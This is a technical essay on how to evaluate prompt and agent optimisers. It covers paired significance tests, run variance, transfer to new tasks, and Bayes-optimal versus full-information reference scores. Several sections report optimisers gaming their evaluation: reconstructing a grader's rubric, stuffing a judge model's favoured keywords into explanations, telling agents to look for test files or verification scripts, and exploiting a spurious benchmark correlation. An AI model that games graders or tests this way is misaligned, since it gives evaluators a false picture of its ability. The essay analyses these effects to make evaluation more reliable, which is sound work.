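A paired test compares the results of two prompts on each task. On 250 held-out mathematics problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.8% with the seed prompt and 90.4% with GEPA's prompt. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of problems, the 7.6-point difference would have a standard error of 3.0 points. But the model solved 204 of the problems with both prompts and failed 21 with both, and these problems don't help show which prompt is better. Of the other 25, it solved 22 only with GEPA's prompt and 3 only with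 the seed. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to 1.9 points.

McNemar's test calculates how often 25 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 3:

p = 2 × (2,300 + 300 + 25 + 1) / 2²⁵ = 0.00016

The four numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 22, 23, 24 or 25 heads, and the factor of 2 accounts for getting that many tails instead. For DeepSeek the split was 18 to 4, which gives p = 0.004.

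McNemar's test only works for answers scored as right or wrong. For partial credit, an evaluator can use a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two prompts' scores on each task and counts how often the total difference is at least as large as the observed one. Giummarra and colleagues ran 10,000 permutations per comparison and got p-values of 0.0002 for Qwen and 0.0047 for DeepSeek, in line with McNemar's test.

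Both tests assume that the evaluator picked the prompt without looking at these scores. Hu and Tang note that choosing the best of several candidates before testing, or reusing the same questions over many rounds, removes the guarantee on the error rate. An evaluator should therefore apply the test to held-out tasks after the search has ended. Testing several prompts or models also raises the chance of a false positive. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on.

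### GEPA and SkillOpt on two models

In a study published in October 2026, Giummarra and colleagues checked whether the large gains reported for GEPA and SkillOpt would appear on other models. They ran compressed versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on Apple computers, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the new prompts and skills. Each model attempted the same held-out tasks in four conditions: the one-line seed, GEPA's prompt, SkillOpt's skill, and a human-written prompt. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. All figures are out of 100.

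| Benchmark | Model | Seed | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

GEPA gave the best result on mathematics for both models. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line seed. With Qwen, GEPA returned the seed unchanged, and all 500 responses were identical to the seed's. The hand-written prompt scored more than two points below the seed on both models, so the seed was already a strong prompt for this task.

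SkillOpt's loss with DeepSeek came from the one edit accepted out of 20 proposed. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers, for example to answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This raised the selection score by 0.8 points, presumably because a few reference answers in the selection set included such qualifiers. On the test set, the longer answers matched the reference answers less well.

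After Holm's correction for the eight comparisons between an optimiser and the seed, GEPA's two gains on mathematics and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA remain significant. SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain with Qwen on mathematics is no longer significant because its p-value rises from 0.046 to 0.19.

### Repeating the search

A paired test shows whether the prompt from one run beats the seed. It does not show what the optimiser would produce if someone ran it again. With R runs and n test tasks, the uncertainty in the average gain has two parts:

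standard error ≈ √(s²/R + σ²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, and adding more test tasks does not reduce it. The three long GEPA runs on HotpotQA that Spangher and colleagues reported have a standard deviation of 9 points. The average of those three runs would be uncertain by about 5 points even with an unlimited test set, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 21 runs.

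Giummarra and colleagues ran each search once per experiment, but ran the whole Qwen experiment twice. On mathematics, SkillOpt led GEPA by 86.4% to 85.2% the first time, and GEPA led by 90.4% to 86.4% the second time. Server failures caused 24 to 40 failed calls per condition in the first experiment. The researchers chose the second as their main result after seeing both, on the grounds that it ran without interruption.

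Scores can vary even more when agents learn as they work. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reran two methods in which an agent builds up written notes across tasks. Adding the notes increased the variance between runs in 71% of cases, and the best and worst runs of the same experiment differed by up to 10 points.

AppSci-Bench illustrates how little three runs can show. Srivastava and colleagues compared agents built with and without the instruction to optimise. They tested three models, each in the benchmark's own scaffold and in the model developer's coding tool. They made three builds of each kind for every combination of task, model and scaffold, 252 in total. The table gives the effect of optimisation in points, averaged over the seven tasks.

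| Model | Scaffold | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | AppSciAgent | −9.4 | −21.0 to +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | +2.9 | −4.4 to +10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AppSciAgent | −2.7 | −15.7 to +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | −1.4 | −14.6 to +11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | AppSciAgent | +2.0 | −6.0 to +10.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | −8.3 | −16.3 to −0.3 |

None of these effects is significant after Holm's correction, but this is poor evidence that optimisation makes no difference, because several of the intervals are wide enough to include a gain or a loss of 10 points. For a single task, there are only 20 ways to label three of six builds as optimised, so a permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/20 = 0.10, however large the effect. Combining seven tasks helps, but not enough. Interval widths shrink with the square root of the number of builds, so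 narrowing an interval from ±13 points to ±3 would take about 19 times as many builds, or nearly 60 per cell.

A few failures can also dominate an average over three agents. Most of the 9.4-point loss for Claude Opus 5 came from the invoice task, where two of the three optimised agents returned answers in the wrong format. Without that task, all six effects are within about 7 points of zero.

The model behind an API can also change between the baseline test and the optimised one. Yang and Li scored a prompt at 0.873 on GPQA, but 48 hours later the identical prompt scored 0.650. They attribute the drop to a change on the provider's side. In other tests, a gateway sent some of their requests to a different model during an outage. An evaluator who scored the seed prompt and the optimised prompt on different days could mistake either event for an effect of the prompt. It is safer to alternate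 the two prompts in one session and record the model name returned with every call.

### Transfer to new tasks

Held-out tasks usually come from the same collection as the training tasks, so they don't show whether a gain extends to different work. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They gave three optimisers 200 attempts each to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks, then tested each resulting agent on those tasks plus 10 new ones. In a second phase, each optimiser had another 200 attempts on all 22 tasks.

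GEPA rewrote only the prompt. Meta Harness edited the scaffold's code, and RELAI-VCL could change both but rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. Each agent attempted every task twice, so it is easy to convert the reported percentages into successful attempts:

| Agent | 12 optimised tasks | 10 new tasks | All 22 after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
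| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

The paper's transfer score pools the 12 old tasks with the 10 new ones. GEPA scored 54.5% on this measure, below the baseline's 56.8%, but the difference is only one attempt in 44. The middle column shows the scores after subtracting the old tasks, and its figure for RELAI-VCL matches the 65% that Wang and colleagues report on new tasks alone. Meta Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, which is not visible in the pooled score. Differences of a few attempts out of 20 could easily be chance, and each optimiser ran only once.

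GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase, and much of the new text consisted of lessons for three named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. These lessons are useless on other tasks. RELAI-VCL made general changes, such as adding a check that the agent must complete before declaring a task finished. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains build up over repeated optimisation only when the search itself guards against regressions. Their experiment is too small to establish this, and they work at RELAI, which developed the winning method.

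The optimisers had trained on all 22 tasks by the last column, so its results do not measure transfer to new tasks. GEPA's recovery to 32 successes might disappear again on a third set of tasks.

### What the gain consists of

Giummarra and colleagues distinguish three ways an optimised prompt can raise a score. It can lead the model to solve problems it previously got wrong. It can help the model turn an answer it already had into a complete response that the grader can read. It can also let more requests finish, which raises the score because a call that times out scores zero.

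They then examined every mathematics problem on which DeepSeek's result changed. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 problems:

- In 12 of them, the model with the seed prompt had used up its limit of 4,096 tokens and returned nothing.
- In the other 6, its answer had been mathematically correct but in a form the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°.

The audit found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected visibly faulty reasoning. The prompt contains instructions to output only the final answer in a box, keep exact values instead of decimals, and write multiple-choice letters in a particular way. The average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. Of the four problems that the model solved with the original prompt but not with GEPA's, three had missing or cut-off answers and one had a wrong value.

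The rise from 85.2% to 90.8% is real, but it is weak evidence of better mathematics. It isn't evidence against it either, because nobody could inspect the reasoning behind the 12 empty responses. A simple follow-up test would be to rerun the seed with a higher token limit and a more tolerant parser. If its score rose to about 90%, the gain would be due to the test conditions, and a developer with a generous token limit would see little of it.

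The evidence on Qwen is less clear. One call timed out with each prompt, so GEPA's 7.6-point gain did not come from fewer timeouts. Giummarra and colleagues did not classify Qwen's changed answers in the same way. Most of the gain came from the 52 intermediate algebra problems, where the score rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. But the new prompt also told the model to avoid exhaustive searches and finish within bounds, so some of the extra correct answers may again be ones the model had previously failed to complete.

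SkillOpt's result with Qwen shows why evaluators should not simply leave out failed calls. Nine calls timed out with the skill and one with the seed. Among completed calls, the skill scored 89.6% and the seed 83.1%, an apparent gain of 6.5 points. On the problems where both calls finished, the gain was only 3.8 points. The calls that time out are probably on harder problems, so dropping them inflates the score of whichever prompt times out more often.

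### Knowledge, physical and protocol headroom

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, November 2026) sorts headroom into three kinds by cause. Knowledge headroom comes from facts or abilities that the model lacks. Physical headroom comes from limits on input or output length. Protocol headroom comes from misread instructions and answers in the wrong format. Yang and Li argue that optimising the prompt can recover only protocol headroom.

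To test physical headroom, they limited answers to 150 tokens. The model's score fell to 0.15, and all six prompting methods stayed at the lowest score the grader gives, which shows that a prompt cannot overcome a very tight limit. But with DeepSeek's limit of 4,096 tokens, GEPA's prompt recovered 12 answers by making the model more concise. Whether an output limit is a physical barrier therefore depends on how much of the output is unnecessary.

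The test of knowledge headroom used hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With each of six methods, the model answered 2 or 3 of 30 held-out questions correctly. A follow-up with 100 questions found no significant difference between GEPA's prompt and the unoptimised one (p = 0.219). McNemar's test gives that value if six answers change between right and wrong, five in one direction and one in the other. On 190 GPQA questions, five methods scored between 0.853 and 0.868, and GEPA rejected every new prompt in 28 rounds. GEPA had learned some correct chemistry and physics rules from the Humanity's Last Exam questions, but these rules did not help on new questions.

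This is reasonable evidence that short searches do not supply missing knowledge, but weaker evidence that no prompt could raise these scores.

They claim more broadly that structured prompt search gives no significant gain on strong reasoning models. On three business-style tasks, they optimised a prompt built from separate parts, such as a role, constraints, examples and output rules. One search began with the plain version of this prompt. On qwen3.8-flash, the resulting prompt scored 0.666 on financial analysis, 0.977 on contract extraction and 0.844 on mathematics, all within 0.001 of the unoptimised prompt's scores.

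Another search started from a prompt already altered by rules meant to suit the model, and it gave far less stable results. On financial analysis, three of five runs with different random seeds collapsed to between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other two scored 0.56 and 0.57. The plain, unoptimised prompt scored 0.667, so all five runs lowered the score. Reporting only one of the two better runs would have hidden the collapse. In their abstract, Yang and Li attribute the collapse to unconstrained search, but both searches edited the same kind of structured prompt. The altered starting prompt is the more likely cause, because it scored well below the plain prompt and a short search could not repair it.

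These searches were very small. The standard set-up had 5 development tasks, 8 validation tasks, 20 held-out tasks and a search budget of 8, whereas GEPA used 445 attempts to find its mathematics prompt for DeepSeek. Twenty held-out tasks can also show only large differences. If answers are simply right or wrong, at least six must change, all in the same direction, for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05, and that is a difference of 30 percentage points. Yang and Li treat changes within 0.01 as noise, but they got that band by rerunning the same prompt on the same tasks, so it excludes the variation that comes from drawing a different 20 tasks. Their null results are therefore little evidence about what a longer search would find.

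### Reconstructing the grader's rubric

Yang and Li report null results except for GEPA's gain with gpt-6 on financial analysis, and they attribute part of that gain to rubric reconstruction. GEPA inferred the grader's rules from feedback that scored each aspect of the failed answers separately. It then added a section of style rules that required a particular two-part summary and specific metrics, with a warning that violations would score zero.

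The printed scores do not all agree. In the main text, GEPA's prompt scores 0.8914 and the unoptimised prompt 0.7039, which is a gain of 0.19. Yang and Li nevertheless give the gain as 0.14. That figure matches the appendix, where GEPA's prompt scores 0.8441:

- total gain: 0.8441 − 0.7039 = 0.140
- loss when the style rules are removed: 0.8441 − 0.8092 = 0.035
- remaining gain: 0.8092 − 0.7039 = 0.105

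The estimate that a quarter of the gain came from the rubric is the 0.035 drop after removing the style rules, divided by the gain of 0.140. Yang and Li do not explain the figure of 0.8914. If it is an earlier score for the same prompt, rescoring that prompt changed the result by 0.047, more than removing the style rules did. The 0.035 drop is also small for a test of 20 tasks. Nearly all of it comes from a fall in the accuracy component from 0.687 to 0.617, equivalent to about one and a half tasks. The prompt's text shows that GEPA reconstructed part of the rubric, but how much of the gain this explains is very uncertain.

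The remaining 0.105 may not all be genuine improvement. Yang and Li attribute it to clearer instructions about the order of calculations and accounting terms, but they calculated it by subtraction, and other parts of the prompt could also reflect the grader's preferences.

Some reconstruction is harmless or even useful. If users need a two-part summary, a prompt that asks for one describes the task better than the seed did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of gaming, in which a language model graded an agent's explanations of its decisions. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with standard text full of them. This text raised the score without adding any information.

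Instructions about the grader can also be general enough to pass a transfer test. On Terminal-Bench, GEPA's prompt told the agent to inspect the verification script before configuring a web server, and RELAI-VCL's code searched for test files before finishing any task. An agent that looks for the tests may do better on every new task in the benchmark but no better in a workplace that has no test files. To separate this effect from improvement at the task, an evaluator can remove any test files the agent can access and rescore both prompts with a second grader that follows the same task description but uses different scoring rules. Any remaining gain is less likely to depend on the original grader.

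## Building a full-information reference

Once an evaluator knows that a gain is real, they can ask how much more the agent could have gained. The full-information reference usually overestimates this, because it uses hidden facts that the agent under test can't see. A fairer target is the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best policy for an agent that sees only its own observations and knows how the hidden facts are distributed.

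### A buyer with one offer

Suppose a buyer values an item at 100. The seller has a secret minimum price, equally likely to be 40 or 60, and accepts any offer at or above it. The buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the seller accepts, the buyer earns 100 minus the price, and otherwise nothing.

A buyer who knows the minimum offers exactly that amount. This earns 60 from one kind of seller and 40 from the other, or 50 on average.

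A buyer who doesn't know the seller's minimum can offer 40, which earns 60 half the time, or 30 on average. An offer of 60 always succeeds and earns 40. Offers between 40 and 60 cost more than 40 and still fail against the seller with the higher minimum, while offers above 60 cost more than necessary. The Bayes-optimal offer is therefore 60.

| Policy | Offer | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 20 |
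| Optimised | 65 | 35 |
| Bayes-optimal | 60 | 40 |
| Full information | The seller's minimum | 50 |

The optimiser's gain of 15 looks quite different against the two references:

share of the full-information gap closed = (35 − 20) / (50 − 20) = 50%

share of the closable gap closed = (35 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 75%

The closable gap is the distance from the baseline to the Bayes-optimal policy. It makes up 20 of the 30 points in the full-information gap, so no uninformed policy can close more than 67% of the full-information gap. An evaluator who knew only that a policy had closed 50% of the full-information gap might keep searching for another 15 points when only 5 are available.

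The remaining 10 points are what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = average of the best payoff for each state − best average payoff of any single action

The first term describes someone who learns the facts before acting, and the second describes someone who has to act before learning them. Here the value is 50 − 40 = 10, which is the most the buyer should pay to learn the seller's minimum. The value is never negative, because an informed buyer can always ignore the information. The full-information headroom is the sum of this value and the closable gap.

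The split depends on the mix of sellers. If a fraction q of them have a minimum of 40, offering 40 earns 60q on average, which beats the 40 earned by a safe offer of 60 once q exceeds two thirds. The value of perfect information is 20q up to that point and 40(1 − q) beyond it. It peaks at 13.3 and falls to zero when all the sellers are alike. Changing the mix therefore changes both references, even if the individual sellers stay the same.

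### The best value for given information and actions

A reference also depends on what its policy may do. In an audit of a portfolio agent from October 2026, Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, writes the best attainable value as a function of both information and actions:

J*(I, A) = sup of J(π) over all policies π in Π(I, A)

J(π) is the score of policy π, and Π(I, A) is the set of policies that use only the information in I and take only the actions in A. The supremum (sup) is the highest score these policies can reach or come arbitrarily close to. If the buyer can make a single offer of any size, J* is 40 for the uninformed buyer and 50 for the informed one.

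J* cannot fall when I or A grows, because a policy can always ignore extra information and leave extra actions unused. Likewise, the best possible score cannot fall when an optimiser may change the scaffold as well as the prompt.

The value of information, which is the difference between two such scores, can move either way as the set of actions grows. If the rules allow only offers of 60 and 80, both buyers earn 40 and knowing the minimum appears worthless. If they allow any single offer, knowing it is worth 10. If they also allow a second offer after a refusal, the uninformed buyer can try 40 and then 60. That earns 50, so the information is worth nothing again. (This assumes that the seller doesn't hold out for the second offer.)

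Alzahrani's audit measured this effect in a simulated market. The agent, which contains no language model, divides money among ten assets once a month. A statistical detector estimates the state of the market, a generator produces possible future returns, and a solver chooses the portfolio weights. The market switches between three hidden regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis) and is in crisis on about 5% of days. No asset can exceed 25% of the portfolio, and monthly trading is also capped.

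The simulator records the true regime, so Alzahrani could build policies that use it. These policies have the same limits and trading costs as the agent. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by its volatility. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

| Policy | Knows the regime? | What it may do | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
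| Agent | Estimates it | Choose new weights each month | 0.56 | 10.5% |
| Best static blend | No | Hold one fixed mix of two standard portfolios | 0.78 | 12.4% |
| Switching oracle | Yes | Switch between those two portfolios | 0.84 | 16.0% |
| Regime-weights oracle | Yes | Use separate weights for each regime | 1.06 | 17.2% |
| Path oracle | Yes | Follow the best path of weights in hindsight | 1.28 | 14.7% |

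Over 24 paired simulations, the switching oracle beat the static blend by 0.07 ± 0.08, which is consistent with no benefit. The regime-weights oracle beat the static blend by 0.28 ± 0.08. An evaluator who had tried only the switching oracle could have concluded that knowing the regime barely helps, when that oracle gained little because it could choose between only two portfolios.

The step to 1.28 is harder to interpret. Alzahrani presents it as another expansion of the available actions, but weights that are best in hindsight presumably depend on the returns that followed. If so, the path oracle has more information than the regime alone, and part of its lead comes from that extra information.

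Most of the agent's 0.22 deficit against the static blend also comes from a difference in risk. At the agent's drawdown, the best static blend would score about 0.60, only 0.04 more than the agent. With the same adjustment for drawdown, the three oracles score 0.18, 0.38 and 0.62 more than the static blends.

None of these computed policies is guaranteed to reach J*. The regime-weights oracle uses a standard rule that trades off average return against variance, which does not necessarily maximise the Sharpe ratio. In a separate test, Alzahrani replaced the agent's return generator with clean data from the true regime. The agent's score rose from 0.465 to 1.141, above the oracle's 1.023, a gain equal to 121% of the original gap between them. Alzahrani therefore calls this oracle a reference policy and not an upper bound.

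### Solving the task with the hidden facts

The most dependable references come from simulators whose hidden state the evaluator can read. For a task with a single decision, the evaluator adds the hidden facts to the problem and runs a solver. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and has to ask an operator for the missing facts, such as one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline.

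A plan that breaks a real constraint has a loss of 1. Any other plan is compared with the solver's best:

loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost, up to a maximum of 1

The full-information optimum has a loss of zero by construction. The solver can also measure how much each fact matters. Tang and colleagues define the regret of a missing fact as the loss of the safest plan. The safest plan is the one with the smallest worst-case loss when the fact could be true or false. Unlike the value of perfect information, this measure needs no probabilities.

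A fact can change the payoff without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 without the true price of glucose syrup and $5,110 without the true price of maltose. But the glucose price doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. The maltose price changes the blend and has a regret of 0.093.

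The values of separate facts don't add up to the value of knowing them all. In one routing task, the 10:00 return time has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows everything else. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of zero for the first agent but 0.141 for the second.

Tasks with a sequence of decisions need dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The evaluator first finds the best last action in every state, then uses those values to find the best action one step earlier, and so on:

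V(s) = max over actions a of [reward(s, a) + sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

V(s) is the best expected total reward from state s onwards. If s includes the hidden facts, V(s) is the full-information reference. For the Bayes-optimal policy, the evaluator replaces s with a belief, a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. The number of possible beliefs grows quickly, so an exact solution is practical only for small or specially structured tasks.

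The difference between the two solutions can be large. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent with 46 reachable states and hidden variables. A controller that knew the hidden state needed 18.82 minutes per task, one that tracked a belief about it needed about 27.9, and a language model choosing each move by quick judgement needed 32.96. Belief tracking closed only 36% of the gap between the language model and the informed controller. Looking up to six moves ahead did not improve the result, which suggests that the belief tracker was close to the best policy possible without knowing the hidden state. Most of the gap could not be closed because no available move revealed the remaining information.

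A crude controller that treated the most likely hidden state as certain did far worse, getting stuck in loops and taking 238.8 minutes. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about real coding, because Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people and models gather clues about which of several buttons is biased. A player who already knew which button was biased would always be right, but the best possible player without that knowledge succeeds 67.8% of the time. A model that scored 60% would therefore have reached 88% of the best score attainable without knowing the answer.

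For larger tasks, an evaluator can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent manages orders and supply routes, uses a policy it calls a fair oracle. Every week, this policy updates its probabilities for six hidden factors, using only the observations the language model also receives. It then samples about 200 possible futures, tries a small menu of actions in each, and takes the cheapest action. Language models beat it on some runs because the menu may omit a better action and a single run can be lucky. The reference policy in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a bargaining benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, also plans from exact probabilities for the counterpart's type.

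"Oracle" can mean a policy that knows the hidden facts or one that only makes perfect inferences about them. A paper that reports 80% of an oracle's score has to state what information the oracle had.

### Giving the same model the missing facts

A simpler method is to put the hidden facts in the model's prompt and rerun the test. This needs no solver. Evaluators can also apply it to existing benchmarks by removing details from complete tasks, as *LHAW* (2026) does, and using the score on the original tasks as the reference. Models that could ask a simulated user for the missing details regained part of their lost score, but only GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro regained all of it.

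Tang and colleagues tested four models on Ask2Decide both ways. The table gives the average loss of each model's first plan, so lower is better.

| Model | Must ask for the facts | Told everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.603 | 0.029 | 0.574 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.797 | 0.058 | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.819 | 0.258 | 0.561 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.979 | 0.173 | 0.807 |

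A model's loss when it is told everything comes from poor planning, and the extra loss when it has to ask comes from missing information. For all four models, missing information added more loss than poor planning did. But a smaller extra loss doesn't always mean the model asked better questions. DeepSeek's is slightly smaller than GPT-6.1 Sol's only because DeepSeek fails many tasks whether or not it is told everything. On 17 of the larger tasks, DeepSeek's loss was 1.0 when it had to ask and still 0.59 when it knew everything.

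Unlike the buyer, these agents can get the hidden facts, so they may be able to close more of the gap. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent can't ask for everything at once. On the 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the facts that mattered. A perfect questioner would presumably do better, but the score with all the facts doesn't show by how much.

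Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, provide a rare case with all three scores. They hid details of software repair tasks from SWE-bench and optimised the prompt that told DeepSeek-V3.2 how to question a simulated user. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.140 with the unoptimised prompt, 0.214 after optimisation and 0.387 with the full task description:

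gap closed = (0.214 − 0.140) / (0.387 − 0.140) = 30%

The comparison is slightly uneven because the agent could ask questions in text or through forms in the first two conditions, but only in text in the third. This probably matters little, because the unoptimised text-only score was 0.135. A larger concern is that the optimised score may include selection noise, because Ma and colleagues describe dividing the tasks only into training and validation sets.

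Supplying the facts doesn't guarantee a useful reference, because the model may be unable to use them. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), GPT-4o managed stock no better with the true parameters than when it had to extract them from a conversation (p = 0.66). Similarly, when Alzahrani gave the portfolio agent's return generator the true regime, the Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.041 ± 0.153, because the generator preserved just 29% of the difference in average returns between bull markets and crises. The same information clearly helped the regime-weights oracle.

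Training a new policy on the extra facts is no safer. *gym-invmgmt* (2026) compares inventory management methods by the percentage of an oracle's profit they earn. Three standard formulas gained 10.0 to 14.1 percentage points when they could use information about demand, but the results for trained policies were inconsistent. The informed and uninformed versions were trained separately, and extra inputs can make training harder. More information can't lower J*, but it can lower a trained policy's score, so an informed model's true average score is a lower bound on the full-information optimum.

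### Substitutes when the reference is out of reach

None of these methods works if the evaluator doesn't know the hidden facts. For instance, historical market data don't record the true regime, and the evaluator may never learn a negotiator's private limit. In other cases the facts are available, but the task is too large to solve and no model uses them well. The evaluator then has to choose a weaker reference.

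One option is to use the best known solution as the reference, as Tang and colleagues did for two Ask2Decide tasks that their solver could not finish. However, a better solution may exist, in which case the measured headroom is too small and a later agent may close more than 100% of the gap. A solver can limit this uncertainty even when it fails to find the optimum. If the best known plan costs 100 and the solver has proved that no plan costs less than 95, the optimum costs between 95 and 100.

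Human experts are another option, especially for tasks without a formal model. Their scores are easy to interpret but depend on who took part, how long they had and what tools they used. Experts may also know things the agent was never told, or miss strategies that it finds, so their scores can lie above or below the Bayes-optimal score.

An evaluator can also use a deliberately optimistic bound. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) divides each method's profit by the revenue from meeting all demand without holding leftover stock. With Gemini 3 Flash, the best method averaged 0.538 over 1,320 test cases. The 0.462 shortfall from a perfect score of 1 includes losses that no policy could avoid when demand is uncertain, so it is a poor measure of how much the method could improve.

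Operations researchers have a way to tighten such bounds. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes a general technique that lets a policy use information it would not normally have. The best score with that information is an upper bound for every ordinary policy. *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* (Balseiro and Brown, 2019) notes that perfect information is very valuable in many problems, which limits the technique because the bound can then be far above any attainable score. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) explains the remedy, which is to penalise the informed policy for using the extra information.

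For the result to remain a valid bound, the penalty must average zero for any policy that lacks the information. In the buyer example, an offer of 40 earns 60 from one seller and nothing from the other, an average of 30. A suitable penalty subtracts 30 from the buyer's earnings on this offer when the seller's minimum is 40 and adds 30 when it is 60. Offering 40 then yields 30 with either seller, while offering 60 yields 40 with no penalty. Intermediate offers get a penalty of the same kind and yield less than 30. The informed buyer can now do no better than 40, which is the Bayes-optimal value.

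Finding the ideal penalty requires knowing the expected payoff of each action, which the evaluator doesn't know in a hard problem. But even penalties half the ideal size lower the upper bound from 50 to 42.5, because the informed buyer then gets 45 from the first seller and 40 from the second. The average score of any uninformed policy is a lower bound, so the evaluator can bracket the Bayes-optimal value without computing it.

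### When visible clues give away the hidden facts

A fact may be missing from the prompt and still be predictable from what the agent sees. Suppose that sellers with a low minimum tend to write short descriptions, and that the length predicts the minimum correctly 90% of the time. A buyer who has learned this offers 40 after a short description and 60 after a long one. Offering 40 earns 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average and offering 60 earns 40, so the overall average is 47. The value of perfect information falls from 10 to 3. An evaluator who overlooked the clue would still put the Bayes-optimal score at 40, and an optimised prompt could exceed it.

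In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a prompt optimiser found a clue of this kind. The title refers to a problem from economics, in which people put too little effort into work that mostly benefits others. Two agents each have to choose from a list of options. They can see each option's value, but not which option is unsafe. Each agent can learn the other's unsafe option and post a warning, but has to give up a small task of its own to do so. The team succeeds if both agents choose the most valuable safe option.

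The average score per agent includes 0.35 for the small task, 0.15 for a correct final choice and 0.50 for team success, with 0.10 deducted for a query. If both agents query, warn each other and choose correctly, the score is 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. If both do the small task and then pick an unsafe option, it is 0.35. The value of querying is the difference, 0.20.

In the main version of the game, however, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value. Malenfant deliberately built in this correlation and did not tell the agents about it. An agent that discovers the correlation can do the small task, skip the query and still choose correctly, for a score of 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00. For that agent, querying lowers the score by 0.45. Two agents would also score 1.00 if they learned the hidden facts for free, so agents can close the whole full-information gap by using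 the correlation.

GEPA found the correlation from scores and edited transcripts that did not reveal the unsafe option. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In three separate runs, GEPA's prompts told the agents to treat the highest-valued option as unsafe and choose the next one.

Malenfant then froze the prompts and changed the correlation. The table gives Muse's team success.

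| Prompt | Original correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column is the most informative. In the reversed game the lowest-valued option is unsafe, so an agent can succeed just by choosing the highest value. The unoptimised prompt's perfect score there is therefore no evidence that its queries helped. When value and safety were uncorrelated, GEPA's prompts did far worse than the prompt they replaced.

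In the original game, all three GEPA prompts reached 100% success with Claude Opus 4.8, so the success rate could not distinguish between them. When the correlation changed, the prompt that queried every time stayed at 100%, while the other two, which almost never queried, fell to 12.5% and then to zero.

CREDIT is Malenfant's own method, which uses GEPA to propose prompts but trains and selects them differently. It trains on groups of episodes that have the same visible text but different unsafe options, so no rule based on that text alone can solve every episode in a group. It also rewards a query only if the result is better than in a replay without the query. With Muse, its prompts always led to a query.

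Using a clue can be legitimate. If the correlation also holds where the agent will work, a prompt that exploits it lets the agent ask less, and the Bayes-optimal policy would exploit it too. But the gain will disappear in use if the correlation is an accident of how the tasks were generated. An evaluator can check whether the gain depends on the correlation by rescoring the frozen prompt on new tasks that break it. The evaluator also needs to recalculate the reference scores for those tasks, because removing a clue can lower the score an uninformed agent could achieve.

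## A worked case: the TERMS-Bench negotiation benchmark

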